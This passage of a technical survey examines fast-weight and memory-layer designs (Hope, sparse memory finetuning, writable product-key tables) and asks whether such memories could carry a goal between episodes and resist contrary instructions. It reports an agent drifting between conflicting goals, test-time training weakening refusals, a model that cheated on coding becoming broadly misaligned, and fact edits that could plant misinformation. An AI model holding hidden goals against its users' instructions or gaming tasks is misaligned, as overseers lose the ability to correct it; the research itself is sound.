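A matrix memory that started at zero would therefore stay at zero, and whatever a memory holds is a transformed version of its trained starting weights. Repeated multiplication can also make the memory grow quickly. If each vector is a single number, with k = 1, v = −1, α = 1 and η = 1, each token multiplies the memory by −2, and ten such tokens in a row make it 1,024 times as large. Peng and colleagues found the unrestricted rule unstable in their image models and limited the step size to prevent this growth. Hope's own memories are two-layer networks, so the formula applies to them only approximately.

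In the layers of Sun and colleagues, training fixes what kind of information the memory stores. This is less fixed in Hope, because an early passage can change the keys under which the layer stores later passages and how strongly it writes them. To work out what one write did, an investigator would need the state of all five memories at that moment.

### A chain of blocks

The self-modifying memory is small and changes quickly. Its output goes through the second part of Hope, a chain of larger feed-forward blocks with a simpler update rule. Each block adds up the gradients of the model's prediction error over a set number of tokens, then updates once, and stays fixed between updates. An ordinary Transformer corresponds to a chain of one block that never updates.

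Suppose that three blocks update every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens while the model reads 100,000 tokens without a reset, and that an important fact appears at token 50,000:

| Tokens between updates | Updates in 100,000 tokens | Token at which the block first learns from the fact | Later updates that could disturb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,250 | 50,000 | 3,125 |
| 256 | 390 | 50,176 | 194 |
| 4,096 | 24 | 53,248 | 11 |

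The slowest block's final update comes at token 98,304, so by the end of the text it has learned nothing from the last 1,696 tokens. The faster parts of the model have to retain the information from those tokens.

Every block has its own step size, which affects how long the block retains information as much as its update schedule does. Each update to the slowest block sums 4,096 gradients, so if all blocks used the same step size, the slowest could change as much over the whole document as the fastest, despite updating less often.

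Behrouz and colleagues expect the chain to reduce forgetting. If an update erases something from a fast block, a slower block may still hold it, and training the blocks' starting weights together can restore it to the fast block. If pretraining sets those starting weights, this recovery stops when pretraining ends.

What happens to a block's changes depends on the version of the chain. In the nested version, each block returns to its starting weights when the next slower block's chunk ends. In the example, the 16-token block would reset every 256 tokens and the 256-token block every 4,096, many times within one document. The other two versions run the blocks in sequence or in parallel with their outputs combined. In both, pretraining sets all the starting weights, and the description gives no rule for saving a changed block after a sequence ends. According to the paper, what a model learns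 through test-time training generally "does not persist once the current context is removed". A slow block in Hope therefore keeps its changes longer than faster blocks do, but the published design includes no way to carry them into an unrelated conversation.

### What the experiments measured

The tests closest to continual learning used Hope-Attention, a variant that replaces the self-modifying memory with ordinary attention. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, used their trained feed-forward layers as the chain's starting weights, and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. A comparison model had the same extra training but kept its feed-forward layers fixed, so it could learn new material only through its context.

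In three tests, the models learned to sort texts into categories that were introduced in stages. The first test used 150 kinds of request to an assistant, the second 77 kinds of banking query, and the third 70 Wikipedia topics. Hope-Attention was the most accurate on all three, ahead of the comparison model and two other methods, one that protects weights important to earlier tasks and one that adds an external learner.

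A harder test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little text to train on. The models learned one language and then the other before translating both into English. The comparison model's scores fell almost to their pretrained level. Hope-Attention improved with each added level of memory, and with three it nearly matched the comparison model's scores from learning each language separately. This is the paper's best evidence that updating memory at several speeds helps a model keep old material while it learns something new, although the test covered only two languages in sequence.

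More levels also helped with questions about long patient records and research papers. Behrouz and colleagues conclude that performance falls when the slowest block updates more often, yet they recommend a setting of 2,000 over 512 because it takes less computation and performs nearly as well. If those numbers count the tokens between updates, more frequent updates would have worked slightly better, which would contradict their conclusion.

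For the long-context tests, they trained models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of hidden items found in texts of 16,000 tokens:

| Hidden item | Transformer | Hope-Attention | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-key | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Number | 94.2 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Random identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| One of several keys | 61.4 | 60.8 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
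| Several queries | 29.8 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| Several values | 21.5 | 24.8 | 8.2 | 11.4 |

The first two columns show the effect of the chain alone. Adding it to a Transformer raised scores by about one point on average, excluding the pass-key test. The full Hope model beat Titans by 3 to 7 points on the five harder tests but scored well below both models with attention. On BABILong, Hope, like ATLAS, kept its accuracy up to 10 million tokens. Behrouz and colleagues warn that the scores of all the small models can drop sharply if the models aren't trained on the benchmark's tasks.

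Hope did better in ordinary language modeling. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it reached a perplexity of 14.4 on Wikipedia articles, against 15.6 for Titans and 17.9 for a Transformer. It averaged 58.0 per cent on eight tests of language understanding and common sense, against 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for the Transformer. But the Transformer still led at extracting facts from web pages, scoring 71.4 against 65.9 for Hope and 60.8 for Titans.

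Most of the gain in language modeling seems to come from the self-modifying memory. Removing the chain raised perplexity from 12.2 to 13.0, while computing values with a fixed matrix again raised it to 13.9. The experiment removed the whole chain, so it doesn't separate the benefit of updates made while reading from the benefit of the extra layers and their starting weights.

### Whose memory it is, and when to write

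Nested Learning ranks memories by speed. A company that serves thousands of conversations at once must also decide whose text changes each memory. Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *Memoir*, make this part of the design by dividing a model's weights into four tiers:

| Tier | Belongs to | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | one sequence | potentially on every pass through the model |
| Episodic | one sequence | at the same points, through a smaller learned gate |
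| Slow | all users | in training, and in a proposed "sleep" phase |
| Frozen | all users | never |

The software can carry the first two tiers from one segment of a sequence to the next. The sleep phase, which Jaber and Jaber describe but did not test, would move material from those tiers into the shared slow tier and then reset the fast one. Something from one user's conversation could then affect everyone else's.

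They tested when a model should write to its fast memory. Their model can ponder, meaning it runs the same layer several times before moving on. One version wrote to its fast memory on every repetition, while the other only read from memory while pondering and wrote between passes. Both had 81,738 parameters and learned to recall values stored under keys that interfered with one another.

After 240 training steps, the version that wrote while pondering recalled 52 per cent of the values and the read-only version 66 per cent, averaged over 12 pairs of runs. The read-only version scored higher in 10 of the pairs. After 960 steps both scored 100 per cent, so writing while pondering slowed learning on this task, but the test was too easy to reveal any lasting disadvantage. The version that wrote while pondering also made about seven times as many writes. Because the task was built around interference,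 the number of writes could explain the result just as well as their timing.

The model has a component that scores how coherent its internal state is. Before the experiment, a reviewer warned that writing to memory while pondering might improve this score merely by changing the memory to agree with the current state. This didn't happen, and the component became better at telling coherent states from corrupted ones as training went on.

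### Continual learning within one sequence

Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, use "continual learning" more narrowly, to mean that a model takes in new information token by token without overwriting what it read earlier. The model's memory is one matrix per attention head, which starts at zero for each new sequence, and a learned gate makes its contents fade. The software can resume an interrupted sequence by passing on the matrix and, in versions that learn from a window of recent tokens, the last few key-value pairs.

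The main change is that this design stores a token's value under the previous token's key, whereas a delta-rule layer stores it under the token's own key. The memory therefore learns what comes next, much as in In-Place Test-Time Training. The design also divides the step size by the squared length of the key. In the error-correcting version, with no fading and a write strength of 1, a single write then makes the matrix return exactly the new value for that key.

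Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 130 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The error-correcting version had a perplexity of 17.1 on held-out web text, against 17.3 for Gated DeltaNet and 17.4 for a Transformer. On Wikipedia articles it did worse than Gated DeltaNet, 33.0 to 31.0. In a separate test, models trained to add numbers of up to 32 digits had to add numbers of 33 to 48 digits. A version that writes plain values from a window of recent tokens scored 87 per cent. The error-correcting version, despite its lead on web text, scored only 69 per cent, close to the Transformer's 66. All these tests stay within one sequence, so they measure how well the matrix uses its space, not whether what it learns lasts beyond that sequence.

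### Between context and training

It is harder to say where context ends and training begins when a model's memories update at several speeds instead of two. If Hope's chain had an added block that updated every million tokens, the block would never change during a conversation of 100,000 tokens, so it would behave like any other trained weight. But if a company ran an assistant as one unbroken sequence of 50,000 tokens a day, the same block would update every 20 days. The weights in use in June would then differ from those safety-tested in January, although nobody had started a training job. Behrouz and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that such a model has no separate training and test time.

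In practice, a boundary remains in the software because the operator decides when a block resets and whether users share it, however fast the block updates. The source of the text also matters, because developers select the pretraining data, while a block that learns in use takes in whatever users and websites supply.

No published experiment on these designs tests learning over a deployment. Such a test would run a model through many unrelated conversations without resetting its slow blocks, and check at intervals what it had gained and lost. The closest precedent is an experiment by Rannen-Triki and colleagues, who ran a simpler method through 100 books and found that it did better when it was reset between books. Behrouz and colleagues do not claim that Hope would avoid the problem, and they write that forgetting is not "solved", because a network with limited capacity has to lose some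 old information to make room for new.

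## Memory layers and sparse updates after deployment

Most of the memories described so far store new items in the same weights as earlier ones, so every write can damage what is already there. Memory layers reduce this overlap by using a table with a million or more entries. Each token uses only a few entries, so unrelated facts can occupy different parts of the table. Researchers first developed these layers to give models more knowledge with little extra computation, and later began using them to update models after release.

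### Looking up a few entries in a million

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced the feed-forward layer in up to three blocks of a Transformer with a lookup table. Each entry in the table has a key and a value. For each token, the layer computes a query and uses it in three steps:

1. It finds the k entries whose keys best match the query. A typical k is 32.
2. It turns the matching scores into weights that add up to 1.
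3. It returns the weighted average of the k values.

A memory layer does almost the same calculation as attention. Attention computes its keys and values from the text in the context, but a memory layer's keys and values are parameters that gradient descent sets during training. The layer uses only a tiny fraction of its weights for each token, whereas an ordinary feed-forward layer uses all of them. A developer can therefore add billions of parameters to a memory layer with hardly any extra computation per token.

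Comparing each query with a million keys would cancel this saving. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, avoid the problem by splitting the query into two halves, q₁ and q₂, and keeping two lists of half-keys, a and b. Each pairing of a half-key from the first list with one from the second is the address of one entry, so two lists of 1,000 half-keys address 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million entries. The score of entry (i, j) is the sum of two smaller scores:

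s(i, j) = aᵢ · q₁ + bⱼ · q₂

The layer scores two lists of 1,000 half-keys instead of a million full keys. It keeps the best 32 from each list and compares the 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries they form. These always include the 32 highest-scoring entries in the whole memory. If half-key i is not among the best 32 in its list, at least 32 others score higher, and pairing each of those with half-key j from the other list gives at least 32 entries that score higher than (i, j).

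With about a million memory entries, the 2019 model processed 35,700 words per second using product keys and 1,200 using full keys. Product keys also spread use more evenly across the entries. In a table of 147,000 entries, the model used nearly all of them with product keys and only 10 per cent with full keys.

The extra capacity helps most with factual questions. Berges and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model that scored 32.6 on TriviaQA. Adding a table of 1 million entries raised the score to 42.9, and a table of 64 million entries raised it to 62.1. Llama 2 7B, which took ten times as much computation to train, scored 64.0. At 8 billion parameters the gain was smaller, from 63.6 to 68.2, and the score on one of two coding tests fell slightly. Replacing six feed-forward layers worked less well than replacing three, so the table can't take over everything those layers do.

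### Read at inference, written in training

In the original design, a memory layer reads from a fixed table during a conversation and saves nothing to it, despite what the name suggests. The choice of entries changes from token to token, but the table is part of the slow weights and stays identical to the released version however many conversations the model has.

The same is true of *Engram*, a related kind of table already in released models, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). It uses a fixed formula rather than learned keys to convert the last few tokens into row numbers, so the same short phrase always leads to the same rows. The layer then compares what it retrieves with the context and suppresses anything that doesn't fit. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has these tables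 in two of its blocks, and *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a related design in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. An engineering study, *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), calls the Engram table "static and immutable during inference".

To change a memory layer's table after release, a developer can run a training job that alters a few entries, or a designer can build the layer to write to its table as it reads.

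### Choosing which entries to change

Catastrophic forgetting happens because training on new material changes a weight whenever that helps with the new material, even if the model also uses that weight for other things. Developers can counteract this by mixing in old training data, but the more the model has learned, the more old data they need. They can also use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. LoRA trains far fewer weights than full finetuning, which updates all the original ones, but its matrices still affect every token.

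Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, instead change only a few hundred entries of a memory layer at a time. They look for entries that the new material uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely:

1. Before the updates begin, they run the model on 1,000 random batches of general web text and count how many batches read each entry. They store these counts with the model.
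2. For each batch of new material, they count how often the model reads each entry.
3. They score every entry with the formula below and select the t highest.
4. They take one gradient step that changes only the values of those t entries. The keys, the other values and the rest of the model stay frozen.

The score is TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words that distinguish one document from others:

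score(i) = c(i)/C × log[(B + 1)/(b(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the new batch reads entry i, C is the batch's total number of reads, B is the number of background batches, and b(i) is how many of them read entry i. Suppose entry 1 accounts for 2 per cent of the reads in the new batch, but all 1,000 background batches also read it. Its score is 0, because log(1,001/1,001) = 0. Entry 2 accounts for 0.1 per cent of the reads, but only 9 background batches read it, so its score is 0.001 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.0046. The method changes entry 2 but not entry 1, even though the new batch read entry 1 twenty times as often.

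Changing an entry can affect the model's output only for texts on which the model reads that entry. In the main experiments, the table was in the twelfth of 22 blocks and everything before it was frozen, so the model read the same entries for a given text before and after an update. If none of those entries changed, the output is identical. LoRA and full finetuning can't guarantee this for any text. The list of changed entries is also short enough to keep as a record, which could help with inspection.

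### How much the model forgets

Lin and colleagues used full finetuning, LoRA and sparse memory finetuning to teach 1,000 TriviaQA facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each batch contained paraphrases of a single fact, and the sparse method changed 500 of the memory table's million entries per update. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions, fell by 89 per cent with full finetuning, 71 per cent with LoRA and 11 per cent with sparse memory finetuning. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. In a second experiment, the models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, and the sparse method changed 10,000 entries per update. All three methods learned about equally well, and the sparse one again forgot much less.

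Part of the difference in the first experiment comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The sparse method used plain gradient descent, while the other two used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. One LoRA run with plain gradient descent lowered the NaturalQuestions score only from about 0.14 to 0.09, but it scored 0.58 on the new facts, compared with above 0.7 for the sparse method. The sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW.

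When Lin and colleagues updated every table entry that a batch read, the model forgot much more, so having a table wasn't enough to prevent forgetting. Choosing the most-read entries without considering the background text also caused more forgetting, especially with only 50 entries per update. When they used the TriviaQA questions themselves as the background text, the model learned slightly less and forgot more. The method therefore protects the abilities the model uses on the background text. To protect a model's refusals of harmful requests, a developer would presumably need to include such requests in the background text, but none of these experiments measured refusals.

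All of a fact's paraphrases and its test question typically had 100 to 500 entries in common, but changing far fewer was often enough for the model to answer correctly. For the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, changing 25 of the 169 shared entries was enough. If each update changed 500 entries, 1,000 facts with no overlap would use half the table, so a long stream of facts would eventually have to reuse entries.

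A model can score lower on old knowledge that it still stores. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned one body of facts and then trained only on new ones. Its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered while training on the new facts continued, and then declined slowly. Early training on the new facts had shifted all the old representations together, which hid the old facts without erasing them. Some of the 89 per cent fall could therefore be lost access, which further training might restore.

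### Adding a table to an existing model

Lin and colleagues used a model pretrained with its memory layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) instead replaced three feed-forward layers of an already trained model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so the researchers trained the new layers on general conversations to restore its abilities before teaching it new facts.

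They also tried a different score, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

score(i) = p(i) × log[p(i)/r(i)]

Here p(i) is entry i's share of the reads in the new batch, and r(i) is its share in the background. TF-IDF gives an entry a score of zero if every background batch reads it, but the KL score can still select that entry if the new batch uses it more than usual. TF-IDF preserved NaturalQuestions performance better when the model learned from TriviaQA, while the KL score made learning more stable on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. With full finetuning, the model learned less in the same number of steps, and its error on school mathematics increased.

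The same four researchers then ran a more careful comparison, which Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions with four possible answers each. In one version the tables replaced feed-forward layers, and in another they sat beside them. The two table versions below use the KL score:

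| Version | Medical exam (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Tables replacing feed-forward layers | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Tables beside feed-forward layers | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

Replacing the feed-forward layers did a lot of damage for very little gain. Keeping them and adding the tables avoided nearly all the forgetting, but the model's exam score rose by only 2.5 points, about half the gain from LoRA. With TF-IDF, the same version gained only 0.2 points.

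This result is less favourable than the one in 2025, when the sparse method learned as much as the others. The tables were much smaller, with about 16,000 entries per layer, and the model had little time to learn to use them. Medical exams may also require more than recalling separate facts. The comparison doesn't show whether the sparse method forgets less for the same amount of learning, because LoRA might have forgotten less if its training had stopped at a gain of 2.5 points. Lin and colleagues did vary the settings of each method, and their method had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

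### Editing facts in a phrase table

Cai, Wei and colleagues edit facts in a released model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, which uses short phrases to look up rows in a table. Suppose Alex has moved from one laboratory to another. Questions containing "of Alex" and "does Alex" read different rows, so changing the rows for one wording may leave the old answer in place for the other. The method therefore first has the model rephrase each question in several ways. It finds a change in the table's output that produces the new answer for all the phrasings, then calculates row changes that come as close as possible to this output for all the edits in a batch. It penalizes large changes to the rows for short or common phrases, for the same reason that Lin and colleagues avoid commonly used entries.

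After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5 per cent of the edited questions and to 97 per cent of paraphrases that the method hadn't used. The next best method reached 67 per cent on the paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8 to 85.2 per cent. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96 per cent of its average score on six general tests.

The edits were also easy to undo. When Cai, Wei and colleagues switched off the changes for one fact, the model mostly went back to the old answer. Switching off the same number of unrelated changes had no effect. Undoing an edit requires a copy of the original rows. The edits in this test were deliberately false, so the same method could plant misinformation in a model.

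### Writing to a table during inference

In all these methods, a developer decides when to update the table. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) describes a version that updates its table while it processes text. It still finds entries with product keys, but both the keys and the values are fast weights, which the layer normally updates after every 512 tokens.

For each token t, the layer computes a value vₜ and a gate gₜ between 0 and 1, and reads a value v̂ₜ from the table. The write trains the table to return the next token's value, using the error

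L = ½ Σ gₜ ‖vₜ₊₁ − v̂ₜ‖²

The layer takes one gradient step on each entry the chunk read, after dividing the entry's gradient by its number of reads. This stops an entry from changing too much when many tokens use it. A separate update moves the keys so that the model uses more of the table.

The more entries a token's value is spread across, the less completely one write stores it. If a token reads a single entry and its gate is 1, the write sets that entry to the new value. The experiments used eight entries per token. If all eight have equal weight and the gate is still 1, each entry changes by one eighth of the difference between the new value and v̂ₜ. Their average changes by the same amount, so one write closes only one eighth of the gap.

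This may help explain the results on needle tests. Zhao and Jones trained models with about 112 million ordinary parameters, plus as many as three tables of 262,144 entries each, on sequences of 4,000 tokens. Models without full attention often found fewer than 10 per cent of the hidden items after one reading of the text. A second reading raised this above 50 per cent in many cases, and further readings raised it above 70 per cent. The method still worked on texts of 128,000 tokens, where models with full attention did badly because they had never trained on such lengths.

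The writes also improved ordinary prediction. When Zhao and Jones froze the tables, perplexity on long texts rose considerably. The benefit was small for models with full attention, which learned to keep the gate near zero and so barely used the table. The tables also slowed training to about a third of the speed of the same model without them.

### When the table resets

In the earlier designs, most fast weights reset with each new sequence. The published procedure for this table includes no reset and no gate that makes old contents fade. In the perplexity tests, Zhao and Jones fed the model consecutive 4,000-token segments without resetting it, so the table could carry information between segments and between documents. All the sequences in a batch also share one table, whereas LaCT keeps separate fast weights for each sequence. If a company batched several users' conversations this way,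 one user's text could change the model's output for another.

The same paper includes one of the few tests of a memory that runs for a long time without a reset. The model read six collections of text in turn, including law, medicine, patents and mathematics, each with 4 million tokens. Only the tables could change. The model became better at predicting each kind of text after reading it, but lost much of this improvement as it read later collections.

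A large table didn't prevent this because the stream was long enough to overwrite it. At eight reads per token, 4 million tokens make 32 million reads, or about 122 per entry in each collection if they are spread evenly over 262,144 entries. The layer writes to every entry it reads, and it has no equivalent of the background counts that protect commonly used entries in sparse memory finetuning. Writing to a few entries at a time therefore only delays interference.

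Other designs use sparse writes to remember more of a single long text. *Raven* (Afzal, Bick and colleagues, 2026) has a fixed set of memory slots, and a learned selector determines which ones each token fades and updates. The other slots keep their contents. The model could still find information in texts up to 16 times longer than its training texts. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) reports better recall than Gated DeltaNet, using a much larger memory with constant computation per token.

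*Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveys memories held in parameters and finds that those formed during use mostly last for one request or session, while those formed beforehand usually persist. Zhao and Jones's table doesn't fit this pattern well, because the model writes to it during use and nothing in the procedure clears it.

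### Facts and goals

These experiments mostly store facts, such as a cat's name, an employer or a hidden number. The medical exam and the six collections of text are broader, but they still test knowledge of a subject. None of the experiments tests whether a table can hold a goal. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving text is already a natural way to supply facts, and say the next step should be harder tasks, such as getting better at coding through experience.

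Facts are also the easiest case for their method. A model needs the name of the cat in *Rising Damp* only when someone mentions the series, so the name can be stored in entries that the model rarely reads when processing ordinary text. A goal that influences behaviour in many situations would probably need entries that the model reads for many kinds of text, and TF-IDF tends to leave those unchanged. TF-IDF might still select the entries for a narrower goal, such as one that matters only when the model is writing code, if the background text contained little code.

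## Whether such a memory can carry a goal from one episode to the next

No published experiment appears to test whether fast weights can carry a goal from one episode into another. The nearest evidence comes from related methods, and the rest is argument. A goal that travelled this way would have to meet four conditions:

1. *Writing.* Something in the first episode changes the memory so that it favours the goal, which is more than recording a sentence about it.
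2. *Survival.* The change outlasts the end of the episode, and then the writes that the next episode adds.
3. *Action.* The model steers towards the goal in the later episode although neither the user nor the software has mentioned it there.
4. *Resistance.* The goal keeps some influence when a user asks for something that conflicts with it.

Whether a goal should hold against contrary instructions depends on the goal. Developers want a model to refuse to help build weapons even when instructed to help, but they don't want the model to hold on to a preference it picked up from a stray document when instructed otherwise.

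### Writing a goal is harder than writing a sentence

Saka's experiments with rules about triples of integers come closest to testing the first and third conditions. The successful method trained the model to reproduce the judgements it had made with the rule in its prompt. Saka also tried taking gradient steps directly on the sentence that states the rule. An inner loop that predicts the next token makes the same kind of update when it reads such a sentence, but Saka repeated the update 20 times. After this training, the model recited the rule perfectly but applied it no better than chance.

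The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the model's score at following a different rule from its prompt, before and after the write.

| What the model trained on | Written rule, absent from the prompt | Different rule, in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence stating the rule | 0.50 | not reported |
| Its own judgements, changing late feed-forward layers | 0.86 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
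| Its own judgements, changing a small add-on | 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.81 |
| Correct answers, changing the add-on in steps four times as large | 0.995 | 0.77 → 0.59 |

Experiments with facts support the same conclusion. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold. After training on one statement repeated in two formats, the models could often state the fact but not use it. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher when graders accepted any answer containing the fact than when they required a correct answer to the question. Training on 24 varied examples cut that gap to 3 or 4 points.

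So stating a goal once is a poor way to write it into the memory. In TTT-E2E, which trains feed-forward layers on the context, a ten-word instruction contributes a small part of one gradient step over about 1,000 tokens. The agent's own behaviour seems more likely to write a goal into the memory. An agent that pursues a goal for an afternoon may produce tens of thousands of tokens in which it repeatedly chooses that goal over the alternatives, and TTT-E2E trains on those tokens too. They resemble the varied examples more than the repeated sentence. But Saka's successful writes were separate training jobs with an objective chosen for the purpose, and nobody has checked whether ordinary next-token steps on a model's own output have a similar effect.

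Some methods are designed to produce this result. *Cortex* (2026) uses a frozen copy of a model, given a piece of context, as the teacher, and trains added weights until the model makes similar predictions without that context. A developer could start from this method to move a goal from the prompt into weights.

A much smaller memory can carry something more abstract than a fact, at least over a few turns. In *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*, Haq (2026) gave a frozen GPT-2 a state of 64 numbers that adjusts the model's weights through a small add-on. The model received evidence for a hypothesis over four turns, and by the last turn the earlier turns were no longer in its context. It identified the hypothesis 89 per cent of the time, about as often as a version that could see all the evidence (88 per cent). Setting the state to zero or shuffling it lowered accuracy substantially,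 so the state was carrying the information. The state worked better for the gist than for exact details. In another test, the model ranked an unfamiliar codeword above the alternatives more often than chance but rarely wrote it out.

A hypothesis that shapes later answers is closer to a goal than a fact such as a room number is. But Haq trained the model across whole episodes to use this state after the text was gone. Test-time training layers and Titans are not trained to start a conversation with weights already updated during another user's conversation.

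### A broad influence is easier to overwrite

The second and third conditions are in tension in a key-value memory. The memory needs to return a fact only when a query resembles the fact's key, but a goal has to influence reads in many situations, most of them unlike the one where the model learned it.

Suppose that a matrix memory stores g, a push towards some goal, under the key u, and that every later key and query has length 1 and a component of 0.3 along u. Each read then returns 0.3g plus whatever else it retrieves, so the goal slightly influences every read, even when no input mentions it. But the delta rule treats that 0.3g as an error during each new write. A full-strength write removes 0.3², or 9 per cent, of the g stored under u. If the later keys have nothing else in common, 39 per cent of g remains after 10 writes and less than 1 per cent after 50. A fact stored under a key at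 right angles to all the others would lose nothing.

Real layers change the memory less with each write than this example does, and training could lead them to preserve such a direction. An agent that kept pursuing the goal might also renew it, because the agent would keep storing values that point the same way. Memories that write by plain addition don't erase g, but they add other values to it. Still, the example gives some reason to expect that a broad tendency would fade from a delta-rule memory sooner than a well-separated fact.

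Zhao and Jones found that their writable table also retained old material poorly over long runs without a reset. O'Neill and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary training. After they trained their model on 20 facts, one at a time, as repeated statements, it correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46 per cent when every fact came with varied examples. Retention depended on how they trained the later facts, with no clear effect from how they had trained the earlier ones.

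The same experiment suggests that a goal may not be gone just because it no longer shows in the model's behaviour. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact but still assigned the original statement a higher probability than it had before learning it, typically keeping 69 per cent of the initial increase in log-probability. A goal might leave a similar trace, too weak to affect behaviour by itself but enough to make the goal easier to restore than to learn from scratch.

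### Against a contrary instruction

A goal in the context competes with other text, and the model can work out which text has authority. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent whose system prompt told it to maximise a fund's profits, while the user told it to minimise carbon emissions. In the published transcripts, the model followed the user when it ran without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, it noticed the conflict and kept to the system prompt. Having the goal in text doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, though, and agents that receive the history of an agent that has drifted from its goal often drift too.

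If an update to the fast weights in an earlier episode biases a model towards some outcome, the weights don't record whether the bias came from a developer's order, a user's passing wish or a line on a web page. That might make the bias weaker than an explicit instruction, which is stated in words. But the bias might also influence the model unnoticed by changing how it interprets the instruction.

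The last row of Saka's table is the best evidence that a write can keep a model from following its prompt. The model had learned its rule almost perfectly and had lost most of its ability to follow a different one. That write used correct answers as well as larger steps, so step size may not explain the whole loss. The model also learned a labelling rule, which isn't a goal. Gentler writes lowered the model's score by only 1 to 4 points. Writes gentle enough to let the model keep following its prompt may therefore be too gentle to make a goal persist when someone instructs the model otherwise.

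Updates at inference can also work against the values a model learned in training. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that updating a model on what users type can weaken its refusals.

### The case that this is context in another form

In *ATLAS*, Behrouz and colleagues call what their memory does "test time memorization" rather than training, because the memory stores and retrieves things within one context without changing the trained parameters or starting state. They write that once the operator clears the memory, typically "no persistent learning or skill acquisition carries over" to a new context. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining test-time memory as state specific to a sequence and separating it from updates to the pretrained parameters.

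With the slow weights fixed, the contents of a fast-weight memory W depend only on the text the model has processed, apart from small rounding differences. Anything that looks like a goal in W therefore came either from training, which developers can test in advance, or from words in the context, which somebody could have read. On this view, W is a lossy, compressed copy of the conversation and deserves about as much suspicion as the conversation does.

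That argument works only if the text exists and is short enough to check. It's convincing for a 40-page contract. But after an agent has worked continuously for a month, nobody will reread several million tokens to find out why it favours one supplier, even if the company has kept them all.

### The case that these are weight updates

The other view is that updating fast weights is a kind of finetuning. Fast weights have the same form as trained weights, and gradient descent changes them. In TTT-E2E and In-Place Test-Time Training, they belong to the feed-forward layers that store much of what the model learned before release. A developer who took the same gradient steps on the same text and saved the result would be finetuning the model.

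Finetuning can change a model's behaviour in ways that no sentence in the data asks for. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) states that a change to a model's parameters can alter its behaviour anywhere, not only on the task that prompted the change. It cites findings that harmless training data can erode safety training, and that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. So although a goal in W would have to come from text that somebody could have read, that text might contain nothing a reader would recognise as the goal.

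It is unclear how far those findings apply to an inner loop. They come from training jobs with many examples, whereas most inner loops take small steps on one document, update only part of the model, and then reset. The comparison with finetuning is strongest for TTT-E2E and weakest for a delta-rule matrix, where each write changes what the layer returns for one key.

Both views are right, but one describes how long the memory lasts and the other describes its form, which is why the names can be confusing. *Real Long-Term Memory for AI* (2026) saves the ordinary keys and values of attention to disk and calls them long-term memory instead of a cache because they are durable. *ATLAS* rejects the word "training" for a network whose weights change by gradient steps, because those weights are not kept.

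### The operator decides when to reset

The first view depends on the memory being cleared, but an operator can skip that step or save a copy first.

Prefix caching already saves such copies, but each one holds the state at a single point. *HiState* (2026) explains that the software can't roll a saved state back to an earlier point. If it has the state after token 7 and needs the one after token 5, it must reread the text from an earlier checkpoint or from the beginning. An operator who kept only Friday's fast weights couldn't recover Thursday's from them.

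*Hibana* (2026), a system for running agents on a single machine, saves states to disk when a coding agent pauses to wait for a tool. The paper also describes subagents that start from the same beginning of a conversation and explore different branches of it. The serving software SGLang can already use one snapshot for many separate requests through prefix caching, which LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes.

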